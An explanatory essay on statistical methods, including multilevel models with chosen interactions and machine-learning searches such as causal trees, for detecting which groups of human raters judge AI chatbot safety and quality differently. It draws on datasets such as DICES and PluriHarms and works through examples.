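# Finding Who Disagrees About AI Behavior: Multilevel Models and Machine-Learning Estimates of Heterogeneous Effects

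## What it means for raters to disagree about AI behavior

Developers of AI chatbots depend on people to judge what the chatbots write. A person reads a conversation or a single response and answers a question about it, such as whether it is safe, how harmful it is on a scale from 0 to 100, or which of two responses is better. The person is called a rater (or an annotator, in many papers), and the thing judged is called an item. Developers use the answers to test chatbots and to train them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model learns to predict people's preferences and the chatbot then learns to write responses that the second model scores highly.

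Raters often disagree. Some disagreement comes from haste, or from items that nobody could judge with confidence. Some follows a pattern, in which raters of a certain age, country or attitude react more strongly than others to a certain kind of content. Researchers look for such patterns in two main ways. They can name the likely combinations of rater and content in advance and estimate their effects in a multilevel model, a regression that also estimates how individual raters and items vary around the overall pattern. Or they can use a machine-learning method, such as a causal forest, to search for groups of raters who respond differently. Other researchers think recorded traits explain too little of people's judgments to be the right target for either method. Comparing the two methods requires an exact definition of the pattern, which excludes much ordinary disagreement.

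### How researchers collect and record ratings

In 2023 a team based mainly at Google released DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), a dataset of safety ratings (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). The team started with conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. For one part of the dataset, they recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for balance by race and age, and had every rater judge the same 350 conversations. Raters answered yes, no or unsure to 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply, such as whether it could lead to serious harm or incited hatred. The team then dropped 19 raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 raters and 350 conversations, or 36,400 ratings.

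The table of results has one row for each pair of a rater and a conversation. The machine-learning library TensorFlow distributes it with columns for the conversation, the rater, the rater's race, age group and gender, the severity of the conversation as judged by experts, and the rater's overall verdict. With invented entries, four rows might look like this:

| item_id | degree_of_harm | rater_id | rater_race | rater_age | Q_overall |
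|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Extreme | 4 | Black | Gen Z | Unsafe |
| 17 | Extreme | 9 | White | Gen Z | Safe |
| 52 | Benign | 4 | Black | Gen Z | Safe |
| 52 | Benign | 9 | White | Gen Z | Safe |

Rater features, such as race and age, stay the same across every item a rater judges, while a content feature, such as degree of harm, stays the same for everyone who judges that item. Each verdict is specific to one rater's judgment of one item.

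Each rater's overall verdict summarizes their answers to several questions. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), which analyzes these ratings along with others on 990 further conversations, describes the rule. Any "unsafe" answer makes the overall verdict Unsafe. If there are none, any "unsure" answer makes it Unsure, and otherwise it is Safe. A rater who objected only to the chatbot promoting a brand would therefore have the same entry in the last column as a rater who saw incitement to hatred.

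Other studies collect finer judgments. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a request for help with child trafficking marked the top. The study also recorded 31 demographic and psychological measures for each rater and 64 features of each prompt, so an analyst can examine a very large number of combinations.

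Much training data instead consists of preference pairs, in which a rater sees two responses, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt x and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model sets the probability of picking y₁ at σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where r is a numerical score for each response and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any difference in scores into a probability. The formula has no term for the rater, so it assumes that the same scores apply to everyone. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists differences between raters as one way real preferences violate the model.

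### What a majority label discards

Most annotation projects use only three to five raters per item, according to Aroyo and colleagues, and many then publish only the majority's choice or an average. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) note in *Position* that major public preference datasets either have one rater per item or combine several raters' judgments into one consensus label. HelpSteer2, one such dataset, at first included only the mean of five raters' scores, and its makers released the individual scores later. *Position* also cites an analysis of HelpSteer2 and another dataset, MultiPref, that found disagreement in more than 30% of examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error.

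A single majority label hides the size of the split, so a vote of 53 to 51 looks the same as a unanimous one. It also hides who voted each way. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) note in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that majority voting always discards the ratings of people with less popular opinions, and that this moves the estimate away from the true population average because the discarded ratings are not a random sample. A rater far from the mean may also know more about the item than the others, for instance because they belong to the community it concerns.

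Even data that keep every choice can also omit how strongly raters feel, because a pairwise choice records which response a person preferred but not how much it mattered to them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) gives the example of a chatbot for students. A minority with low incomes cared a great deal about information on Pell Grants, US government grants for students with financial need, and ordinary preference learning gave that minority too little weight.

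Replacing the crowd with an expert does not resolve the disagreement between raters. In DICES, the expert's label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of the 350 conversations. In nearly all of these, the expert called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe.

### Strict raters, divisive items and heterogeneous effects

Two people may judge the same response differently for several reasons. One may be stricter about everything. Measurement theory calls this the rater's severity, and it shifts all of that person's ratings in the same direction. The response may also be ambiguous or borderline, so that even people who are alike in every recorded respect disagree about it. Or the two people may belong to groups that respond differently to something in the content, such as profanity or a refusal to answer. Only this last kind of difference is a heterogeneous effect.

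The percentages in the table are invented to illustrate the difference. Each cell gives the share of a group that calls items unsafe, first without some content feature and then with it.

| Situation | Group A | Group B | Feature effect in A | Feature effect in B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is stricter about everything | 10% → 30% | 30% → 50% | 20 points | 20 points | 0 |
| Items with the feature divide everyone | 10% → 50% | 10% → 50% | 40 points | 40 points | 0 |
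| B responds more to the feature | 10% → 20% | 10% → 50% | 10 points | 40 points | 30 points |

In the row where items divide everyone, disagreement is as high as it can be for a yes-or-no question, but knowing a rater's group does not help predict the answer. In the row where B is stricter, knowing the group does help, but equally for every item. A study that only measures how much people disagree, or only compares the average ratings of two groups, can therefore miss a heterogeneous effect or report one that is not there.

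An interaction term expresses the idea in a regression. Let g be 1 for raters in group B and 0 for raters in group A, and let x be 1 for items with the feature and 0 for items without it. The chance of an "unsafe" verdict is then

p(g, x) = a + b·g + c·x + d·g·x

Here a is group A's baseline, b is the extra strictness of group B on every item, and c is the feature effect in group A. The coefficient d is the interaction, the amount by which the feature effect in group B exceeds that in group A. Solving for it gives

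d = [p(1, 1) − p(1, 0)] − [p(0, 1) − p(0, 0)]

which is the standard measure of interaction on the difference scale in VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*.

The literature on machine-learning methods writes the same quantity with conditional average treatment effects (CATEs). Let Y(1) be the judgment a rater would give if the item had the feature, and Y(0) the judgment the same rater would give if it did not. The CATE for group g is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) among raters in that group:

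CATE(g) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | G = g]

The heterogeneous effect is CATE(1) − CATE(0). This equals d when the observed percentages reflect the actual effect of adding the feature. That condition is most secure when researchers assign the feature at random, and otherwise it rests on assumptions about who rated what. Heterogeneous effects are different from some other effects called interactions. For example, Homan and colleagues report interactions between race and gender, which combine two rater features and do not by themselves show whether raters respond differently to the content.

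Which of these differences an analyst can see depends on the format of the ratings. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) describes how raters use a 0–100 scale. Each rater has a personal baseline and a personal slope, which is the number of points the rater's score rises when the model's estimate of a response's quality rises by one unit. A baseline shifts the scores of both responses in a pair equally, so it doesn't affect which one wins, and a uniformly strict rater looks the same as a uniformly lenient one in preference pairs. Apart from habits such as always choosing the first response, a rater characteristic can affect a pairwise choice only by changing how the person weighs some difference between the two responses. In numerical ratings, however, a rater with a steep slope will appear to react strongly to every content feature, perhaps only because that person likes to use the whole scale.

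Disagreement about a feature also shows up only if the feature varies among the items being rated. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, sampled sets of four responses to everyday prompts from 21 language models. Between 60 and 80% of the sets, depending on the case, contained no response that leaned toward traditional values, or toward what the World Values Survey calls survival values (an emphasis on economic and physical security), so raters who would have preferred such a response could not show that preference.

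Some disagreement comes from individual raters scoring inconsistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores that the same rater gave to pairs of similar prompts. In PRISM, a preference dataset with raters from 75 countries, the typical rater scored more than half of these pairs at least 15 points apart. In PluriHarms, the figure was about a third. Some of these gaps may reflect real differences between the prompts, but *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a separate study in which raters gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Such noise widens the spread of ratings in every group and makes real heterogeneous effects harder to detect.

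In PluriHarms, prompt features explained 27.3% of the variance in harm ratings in one model, while raters' traits explained 2.3% in another. Li and colleagues also found interactions between traits and prompt features, which they describe as small but significant. For instance, political affiliation changed how much weight raters gave to harm to children.

### The lynching tree conversation

Homan and colleagues open their paper with a real conversation in which a user proposes to go looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully answers that it will be there when the user gets back. Of the 104 raters, 35 called the conversation safe, 61 called it unsafe, and 8 were unsure. The majority label is "unsafe", but two raters picked at random would have given different answers 54% of the time.

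The split followed race to some degree. Of the 25 White raters 36% said unsafe, and of the 23 Black raters 70% did, which is 9 people and 16 people. The gap is 34 percentage points. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in such a gap, is

√(0.36 × 0.64 / 25 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 23) ≈ 0.14

or about 14 points. A 95% interval runs from roughly 7 points to 60, so the data are compatible with a modest difference and with an enormous one. Gender made much less difference on this item, with 61% of women and 55% of men saying unsafe.

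With a small panel, the published label for this example would depend heavily on which raters happened to be available. A majority of three raters drawn at random from all 104 would choose "unsafe" 63% of the time. The figure would be 29% for three drawn from the White raters and 79% for three drawn from the Black raters.

This example cannot establish a general pattern, and Homan and colleagues offer it only as an illustration. An author looking for an illustration picks an item where the groups differ. Even if Black and White raters had exactly the same chance of saying "unsafe" on each of the 350 conversations, gaps this large relative to their standard errors would appear by chance on one or two conversations in every hundred, or about half a dozen in the whole set. The dataset also allows comparisons by age, by gender, and between ten pairs of racial groups, which give more chances for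 such gaps to appear.

The second difficulty is that a feature effect compares items that have a feature with items that don't, and here there is only one item. A larger panel would not fix this. If Black raters were 34 points more likely to rate each conversation unsafe, including harmless ones, the gap would reflect strictness and the interaction would be zero. If the gap were 4 points on conversations that do not mention racial violence, the interaction would be 30 points. The single item is equally consistent with both explanations, and it would also be consistent with raters reacting to the chatbot's breezy tone.

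Across all the conversations, Homan and colleagues found no clear difference by race alone once they held the other recorded factors constant. Their multilevel models did suggest that some groups respond more strongly to severity than others. Among Indigenous raters, of whom there were only ten, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" verdict rose from 20% for conversations that experts had rated benign to 53% for those they had rated extreme. Among White raters, it rose by only 11 points. The 22-point difference between these increases is an interaction, and it has the right form for a heterogeneous effect because it compares two kinds of conversation as well as two groups.

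### Why an interaction depends on the scale

Suppose that a content feature raises the share of "unsafe" verdicts from 10% to 20% in one group and from 40% to 60% in another. The effects are 10 and 20 percentage points, so the second group appears to respond twice as strongly. Many statistical models instead use odds, the share who say unsafe divided by the share who do not. The odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4 in the first group and from 2/3 to 3/2 in the second, a factor of 2.25 in both. A logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, would therefore show no interaction between the feature and the group, while subtracting percentages would show one of 10 points. Both results are correct because they measure the effect on different scales.

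Effects can also be equal in percentage points but differ as odds ratios. In the earlier table, the group that is stricter about everything goes from 30% to 50%, and the other group goes from 10% to 30%. Both increases are 20 percentage points, but the odds ratios are 2.3 and 3.9, respectively.

VanderWeele and Knol report that if two factors both affect an outcome and do not interact on the difference scale, they must interact on the risk-ratio scale, and vice versa. They conclude that saying an interaction exists on some scale is of little interest, since it means only that both factors affect the outcome. The group with the larger effect on one scale can also have the smaller effect on the other. In one of their examples, a drug raises the chance of a cure from 2% to 5% in one group and from 4% to 9% in the other. The ratio is larger in the first group (2.5 against 2.25), but the gain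 in percentage points is larger in the second (5 against 3). With only 100 doses, a doctor would cure more people by treating the second group.

For decisions about AI behavior, points usually have the same advantage. If a developer removes the feature in the 10-to-20 and 40-to-60 example from responses, every 100 verdicts will include 10 fewer "unsafe" ones in the first group and 20 fewer in the second. Odds allow for the fact that a group already at 95% has almost no room to rise, and they keep a model's predictions between 0 and 100%. A study should state which scale it uses, and reporting both takes little effort. If a feature makes one group more likely to say "unsafe" and another less likely, the effects have opposite signs in points, in odds, and on any other scale that keeps the values in the same order. Epidemiologists call this a crossover interaction.

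### Describing who disagrees and explaining why

Among Black raters, 70% called the lynching tree conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. This description can be useful on its own, for example to someone deciding whom to recruit for the next panel, but it does not show that race caused the difference. Homan and colleagues offer the history of racist violence against Black Americans as a hypothesis to explain it.

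*Methods in causal inference. Part 2* (Bulbulia, 2024) separates two questions that researchers often confuse. The first is about heterogeneous effects, such as whether attending weekly religious services affects people born in Australia and people born in Egypt differently. This is a causal question about attendance, and it doesn't require imagining a change in anyone's birthplace. The second is about the joint effect of changing two things, such as attendance and wealth, and both changes then need a causal interpretation. Most studies of raters ask the first kind of question. A researcher can rewrite a response with and without a refusal and measure how the change affects the ratings of younger and older people. This comparison estimates the causal effect of the refusal in each age group, but only describes how that effect differs by age.

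Showing that a rater's trait causes the different response requires more evidence, because traits tend to occur together. Aroyo and colleagues say they use demographics as proxies for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. In PluriHarms, raters who were not straight reported more experience of online toxicity, and such experience was among the strongest predictors of high harm ratings. When both were in the analysis, Li and colleagues' procedure for choosing predictors kept toxicity experience and left out sexual orientation. A dataset that recorded only orientation might have shown a gap between the groups without any sign that experience explained it.

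## The case for multilevel models with chosen interactions

An analyst who has reason to expect one group of raters to react more strongly to one kind of content can add that interaction to a regression as a single term and estimate its size. Testing every recorded combination is riskier. The rater measures and prompt features in PluriHarms make 1,984 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about 100 of them would look significant even if none had an effect. Analysts can use theory and earlier research to cut the list to a handful. Homan and colleagues concentrated on interactions that involve race because they drew on intersectionality, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's term for the way identities such as race and gender can combine to expose people to discrimination that neither would predict alone.

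A chosen interaction is also easy to interpret and dispute, because it has one coefficient with one interval, and another team can estimate the same coefficient with new raters. Each rating belongs to both a rater and an item, and a multilevel model has terms for both. When a group has only a few raters, the model can also combine their ratings with data from other groups, so that a few unusual people do not produce an extreme estimate.

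### Building the model one term at a time

An ordinary regression for a numerical rating would be

y_ij = a + b·g_i + c·x_j + d·g_i·x_j + e_ij

Here y_ij is rater i's judgment of item j, and the error e_ij covers whatever the other terms leave out. As before, g_i marks group B, x_j marks the content feature, and d is the interaction.

Ordinary regression assumes that the errors are independent, which is false for ratings. If ten raters judge 350 conversations each, the table has 3,500 rows but only ten people. One strict rater raises the ratings in 350 rows, and the regression treats those rows as 350 separate pieces of evidence that the group is strict.

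Random intercepts deal with this by giving each rater and each item a baseline:

y_ij = a + u_i + v_j + b·g_i + c·x_j + d·g_i·x_j + e_ij

The rater's baseline u_i comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_rater, and the item's baseline v_j comes from another with standard deviation σ_item. Including u_i can change a study's conclusions. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) refitted a published analysis of offensiveness ratings with rater intercepts like u_i, and every significant effect of a rater trait disappeared.

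σ_rater also shows how much variation there is between raters for traits to explain. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) fits a model with only rater and item intercepts to several safety datasets, then adds demographics. The demographics improved the fit in all but two datasets, though they reduced the variance between raters by only about 5% on average.

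Raters in the same group can still differ in how they respond to the feature. A random slope s_i·x_j gives each rater their own feature effect, again drawn from a common distribution. Without it, the model gives everyone in a group the same feature effect, and the interval around d comes out too narrow. Items can also have slopes. A term w_j·g_i would give each conversation its own gap between the groups, which is one way to describe the lynching tree conversation. Homan and colleagues mention this option, but none of their reported models includes it.

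Many ratings are ordered categories instead of numbers. Homan and colleagues used a cumulative probit model, in which the terms above (without e_ij) add up to a position η on an unobserved scale of concern. Two cut-points, t₁ and t₂, divide the scale into Safe, Unsure and Unsafe. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1,

P(Unsafe) = 1 − Φ(t₂ − η)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In their fullest model with severity, the cut-points are 0.76 and 1.02. For a White man with a college education and average strictness, averaged over ages and levels of severity, η is 0, and the probabilities are about 78% Safe, 7% Unsure and 15% Unsafe. The standard deviation of the rater intercepts is about 0.85, so an otherwise similar man who is one standard deviation stricter would say "unsafe" 44% of the time.

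### How small groups borrow strength

Suppose that a cell, meaning one combination of rater traits, differs from the overall average by some observed gap. Partial pooling multiplies the gap by a weight:

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here n is the number of raters in the cell, σ is the standard deviation between individual raters, and τ is the standard deviation between the true averages of different cells. The quantity σ²/n measures how much the cell's average could vary by chance, depending on which raters took part. When σ²/n is large compared with τ², the weight is small.

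With 4 raters, σ = 1 and τ = 0.3, the weight is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.25) = 0.26. An observed gap of 0.8 then shrinks to about 0.21. More raters would leave more of the same gap in place:

| Raters in the cell | Weight on the cell's own data | Estimate from a gap of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

Pooling also reduces the uncertainty. The raw gap for four raters has a standard error of 0.5, while the pooled estimate has a standard deviation of 0.26, because it also uses information from the other cells about which gaps are plausible. In practice the model estimates τ from how much the cells differ beyond what chance would produce, and that estimate is uncertain when there are only a few groups.

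The calculation assumes that the cells' true gaps follow a single bell curve. If one group really differs from the rest, perhaps because of a history the others do not share, the calculation still pulls its estimate toward the average, as it would a fluke. *Using Shrinkage in Multilevel Models to Understand Intersectionality*, a simulation study, warns that pooling protects against chance findings only under assumptions that real data are likely to break.

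### The horseshoe prior

Theory sometimes suggests many candidate interactions, most of which are probably negligible. Ordinary partial pooling works badly in this case because if most of the true effects are near zero, the estimate of τ is small, and the model shrinks the few large effects along with the rest.

The horseshoe prior avoids this by giving each coefficient its own multiplier. A prior is the distribution that a Bayesian model assumes for a quantity before seeing the data. For interaction k,

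d_k ~ Normal(0, τ²λ_k²), with λ_k ~ half-Cauchy(0, 1)

The shared scale τ is small, which pulls every coefficient toward zero. The half-Cauchy distribution usually produces multipliers λ_k of around 1 but occasionally produces very large ones, so a coefficient can stay large if the data support it strongly. Each coefficient keeps a fraction τ²λ_k² / (τ²λ_k² + s²) of its estimated size, where s is its standard error. If τ is 0.02 and s is 0.1, a coefficient with a multiplier of 1 keeps 4%. One with a multiplier of 30 keeps 97%, and about one in fifty draws from the half-Cauchy is at least that large. In the simplest case, the prior distribution of this fraction has peaks near 0 and 1, forming the horseshoe shape that gives the prior its name.

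Maurer and colleagues used this prior on between 455 and 1,652 effects at once, far more than a handful of theoretical predictions. But the analyst still has to list the candidate effects, and the model can select only from that list.

### What Homan and colleagues found

The most detailed example of the approach covers 252 raters in the United States and India, 1,340 conversations and 101,286 overall verdicts. Aroyo and colleagues trace the conversations to the 2022 paper on Google's LaMDA, a chatbot that predates ChatGPT, so the replies that troubled raters may not resemble those of current systems.

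Homan and colleagues fitted a series of increasingly complex models. The simplest has only rater and conversation intercepts. The next adds race, gender, age, education and, where they used all the data, the round of collection. The most complex lets race interact with each of the other predictors. A second series uses only the conversations that experts had graded for severity. It replaces the round of collection with severity and tries random slopes that let each rater respond to severity differently.

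The finding that ratings did not clearly differ by race alone comes from the model with interactions, where each race coefficient measures a difference only among college-educated men in the first round of data collection. In the model without interactions, South Asian raters are 1.12 higher than White raters on the scale of concern (95% interval 0.78 to 1.48), Indigenous raters are 0.82 higher (0.21 to 1.44), and East Asian raters are 0.64 lower (−1.01 to −0.27). These differences are still present after adding interactions, but the race coefficients alone no longer measure them.

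The difference between women and men varied unexpectedly by race. Women were more concerned than men by 0.24 among White raters and by 0.69 among South Asian raters, but less concerned by 0.52 among East Asian raters. The interval for the East Asian interaction, −1.46 to −0.08, excludes zero, but the interval for the South Asian one, −0.14 to 1.04, does not. The paper says that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, but it bases that figure on the interaction coefficient alone. Adding all three coefficients that separate the two groups gives a probability of about 2% for East Asian women and 9% for White men, among college-educated raters in the first round.

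A heterogeneous effect would appear in the race-by-severity terms. The estimated interaction for Indigenous raters is 0.23, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.43 and a 99% probability of being above zero. For South Asian and Latine raters, the probabilities are 91% and 88%. For Black raters, the estimate is −0.01, so they responded to severity much as White raters did.

About 8 points of the 22-point difference between Indigenous and White raters' responses to severity come from Indigenous raters' higher baseline, where the same shift in concern changes more verdicts. The published coefficients imply shifts of about 0.89 for Indigenous raters and 0.57 for White raters on the scale of concern. If Indigenous raters had also moved by only 0.57 from their starting point of 20%, they would have reached 39%, a rise of 19 points compared with 11 for White raters.

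Homan and colleagues call the education result striking. Indigenous raters with no more than a high school education seemed far more likely than others to say "unsafe", with an estimated ratio of 3.12 (95% interval 0.79 to 15.71). The interval is wide and includes 1, which would mean no difference. (The paper calls these figures odds ratios, but exponentiating a probit coefficient does not give an odds ratio.) There were only ten Indigenous raters, and the estimate compares some of them with the rest, so one or two people could have produced the result.

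### Testing the group estimates

Partial pooling should have shrunk results like this one, but Homan and colleagues applied it only to the individual raters and conversations. For the race coefficients and their interactions, they report a prior with a scale of 2.5, which is very wide for this kind of model. With 2.5 in place of 0.3, the formula for four raters gives a weight of about 0.96, so a gap of 0.8 would hardly shrink.

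By a rough calculation, with a between-group standard deviation of 0.3, pooling would reduce the Indigenous education estimate from 1.14 to about 0.15 on the scale of concern. Pooling the seven race-by-severity estimates would reduce the Indigenous estimate from 0.23 to about 0.1. Those seven estimates have a standard deviation of 0.11, and their uncertainty alone would produce nearly that much spread even if every group responded alike. These calculations ignore some details, such as the White reference group that all seven comparisons share, but they suggest that the data support a smaller difference than the headline figure.

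There are also few clear results. The fullest severity model has 56 interaction coefficients, and three have 95% intervals that exclude zero, about as many as chance would produce. One of the three is too strong to dismiss as chance. Concern declined with age among White raters, but hardly at all among East Asian raters. That interaction doesn't involve a content feature, though.

### How much the interactions improved prediction

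Homan and colleagues compared their models by expected log predictive density (ELPD). To calculate it, they summed the log of the probability that the model would assign to each actual verdict if it were fitted without that rating, so a higher ELPD means better prediction. Conditional R² is the share of variance that the whole model explains, and marginal R² is the share that the fixed effects alone explain.

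| Model | ELPD | Conditional R² | Marginal R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data: intercepts only | −56,412 | 0.588 | 0 |
| All data: traits and round | −47,374 | 0.604 | 0.281 |
| All data: race interactions added | −47,349 | 0.604 | 0.297 |
| Severity data: intercepts only | −35,303 | 0.545 | 0 |
| Severity data: traits and severity | −26,554 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| Severity data: random slopes added | −26,514 | 0.552 | 0.274 |
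| Severity data: race interactions, no slopes | −26,548 | 0.552 | 0.291 |
| Severity data: race interactions and slopes | −26,510 | 0.556 | 0.266 |

In the full data, 49 interaction coefficients raised the total by about 25 points. Spread over about 85,000 ratings, this gain increases the probability given to a typical verdict by about 0.03%. Much of the gain may have little to do with traits or content, since six of the seven interactions that clearly differ from zero involve the round of collection. In the severity data, adding random slopes, which let individual raters differ in their response to severity, raised the total by 39 points. The race interactions added 6 points without random slopes and 4 with them.

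Adding traits to the intercept-only model raises ELPD by much more, about 9,000 points in each series, but most of this gain is probably an artifact of missing data. Race was not recorded for 44 raters, and regression software normally drops rows with a missing predictor. The intercept-only model does not use race, so it could include their ratings. Because ELPD is a sum of negative numbers, a model fitted to fewer ratings scores higher even if it predicts each one no better.

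This explanation fits the full data well. Everyone in the 350-conversation panel has a recorded race, so the 44 without one must come from the other rounds. If they rated about as much as their colleagues, they supplied 15 to 19% of all ratings, and the total fell by 16%. In the severity data, they would have supplied only 8 to 11% of the ratings, but the total fell by 25%.

Missing Latine raters could account for most of the remainder. The dataset has 36, and 22 of them rated all 350 conversations in the panel. Yet the severity models' estimates for Latine raters are about as uncertain as those for the ten Indigenous raters. Leaving out those 22 would remove another 7,700 ratings, or 14%, and bring the expected fall to between 22 and 24%. This is an inference from published totals, and the number of ratings used to fit each model would confirm or refute it. Either way, the 9,000 points are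 not good evidence that demographics predict safety judgments.

The small gains from interactions don't show that interactions are unimportant, because the test leaves out only one rating at a time. The rest of that person's ratings stay in the data, so the rater's intercept already reflects how strict they are. Knowing that the rater is, for example, an East Asian woman then adds almost nothing. For someone choosing whom to recruit, the relevant test would leave out whole raters and predict their judgments from traits alone. Interactions might do better or much worse on that test.

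### Multilevel studies of newer models

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, applied partial pooling to a much larger group of people and to models from 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. They recruited 23,404 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom and compared 28 models. Each participant chose a topic, held the same conversation with two anonymous models at once, and picked a winner or declared a tie.

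Its formula extends the Bradley-Terry model. For models i and j, the advantage of i with a given participant is

η = (θ_i − θ_j) + (Δu_i − Δu_j)/√3

where θ is a model's general skill and Δu adds up its adjustments for the participant's age group, ethnicity and politics. The chance that i wins is proportional to e^η, the chance that j wins to e^(−η), and the chance of a tie to a separate constant. An adjustment for one group and one model is an interaction between a rater feature and a content feature, with the identity of the model as the content. Unlike Homan and colleagues, Petrova and colleagues pool these adjustments toward zero, and they estimate a separate spread for each demographic trait.

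Age mattered most. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and older. In the United Kingdom, it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups. Ranks can exaggerate these differences, because many lower-ranked models had nearly the same score, so a small change in preference could move one of them several places. The result also does not show what older people disliked, because the models' responses differed in tone, length, accuracy and other ways at once.

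Petrova and colleagues left out interactions between the demographic traits themselves, such as age by politics. They checked this choice using ties and found that these interactions accounted for 7% to 50% of the variation in tie rates between groups. The largest departure from simple addition, 8.5 percentage points, was in the British data on politics and ethnicity, where one cell had only 26 observations. At a tie rate of 10%, a cell that small has a standard error of about 6 points. They also worried that cells combining all three traits would have too few observations and lead to overfitting, although partial pooling is supposed to solve that problem.

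A chosen interaction can also be between two features of the content. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), clinicians rated answers about diabetes from a language model and from other clinicians. The analysis includes random intercepts for raters and cases, and an interaction that tests whether length affects quality ratings differently for the two sources. Choosing this interaction in advance is sensible because a preference for long answers could be mistaken for a preference for AI. The interaction does not show whether some clinicians care about length more than others.

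### Objections to choosing the interactions

The most serious objection is that a model can estimate only the interactions that someone included. The natural test of Homan and colleagues' hypothesis about the lynching tree conversation would be an interaction between race and racial content. Experts had labeled the panel's conversations by topic, and nearly 22% were racial, but the reported models include severity, not topic. The near-zero interaction between severity and being a Black rater therefore doesn't test the hypothesis. The models also include no interaction between severity and either age or gender.

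Supporters can answer that this is a fault in one list of terms, which a better theory would correct. Random slopes can also show when the list is incomplete. In the severity data, adding the race interactions lowered the standard deviation of raters' personal slopes only from 0.157 to 0.153, so race explained very little of the variation in how raters responded to severity. But the slopes don't identify what is missing, so the analyst still has to guess.

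The advantage of naming terms in advance also depends on researchers doing so. Homan and colleagues say they built their models iteratively to explore interactions, then reported the main ones that emerged. Their idea that raters of color are more sensitive to unsafe content came from differences they had already noticed between rounds of data collection. This is a reasonable way to explore data, but it gives up some of the protection of a short list of predictions.

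A second objection is that the simplest interaction between a trait and a graded feature assumes a straight line, in which each step up in the feature has the same effect. Homan and colleagues allowed for curves. For a college-educated White man of average strictness, their coefficients imply "unsafe" rates of about 7% for benign conversations, 20% for debatable ones, 22% for moderate ones and 18% for extreme ones. Nearly all the change comes at the first step, and this rater is slightly less likely to call a conversation unsafe if experts considered it extreme than if they considered it moderate. The straight-line part of the model alone would give 10%, 13%, 18% and 23%. Analysts can add curves for one or two features, but the number of coefficients grows quickly if every trait needs its own curve for every feature.

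Large models may also fail to run. Bayesian software explores possible values of the coefficients with several chains of random steps. The results are usable only if the chains converge on the same answer. Homan and colleagues report that failure to converge is fairly common and that their largest models could take days. Maurer and colleagues' models took between 4 and 12 days each, and they didn't have the resources to include random slopes. Leaving out the slopes makes a model more manageable, but it also makes the estimates look more certain than they are. When Homan and colleagues added slopes for severity, the Indigenous interaction barely changed, but its interval became about 27% wider.

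## The case for machine-learning search over raters and content

No analyst can list in advance every interaction that might matter. In PluriHarms, there are 29,760 ways to combine just two rater measures with one prompt feature. The analyst must also choose a shape for each effect. For example, irritation with refusals might rise steadily with age, level off at 40 or jump at retirement. In *Leveraging machine learning to estimate individualized treatment effects in cluster-randomized trials*, Li, Harhay and colleagues (2026) study medical trials that assign whole clinics or communities to a treatment. They argue that writing out complex interactions quickly becomes infeasible in these trials, and that a wrong formula can bias the estimates.

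A search can also find boundaries that nobody planned for. *Accounting for Individual Differences in Bradley-Terry Models by Means of Recursive Partitioning* (Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis, 2011) analyzed the choices of 192 people who judged photographs of contestants from a German television show. The sample had equal numbers of men and women under and over 30, so an analyst who specified an age interaction in advance would probably have split at 30. The algorithm split the raters at 52 instead and made no other split by age.

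Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, designed the causal tree for data like these, with many recorded features and no known formula linking them to the effect. They offer it as a complement to plans that specify subgroups in advance. Honest estimation finds the groups in one part of the data and estimates their effects in another, so the confidence intervals remain valid even for groups that nobody predicted. Imai and Li (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning*, see the same appeal but warn that algorithms can miss real differences when there are many features and the sample is small.

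### Ratings as an experiment

These methods come from fields such as medicine, education and marketing, where the treatment is a drug, a lesson or an advertisement. For ratings, the treatment W is a content feature. In the examples below, W is 1 if the response refuses the user's request and 0 if it answers. The outcome Y is 1 if the rater calls the response satisfactory and 0 otherwise. X stands for the candidate moderators, meaning all the rater and prompt features that might change the effect of a refusal. The target is the CATE from the first section, with a whole list of features in place of a single group:

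τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe preference data in much the same way, with responses as treatments and differences between raters as heterogeneous effects.

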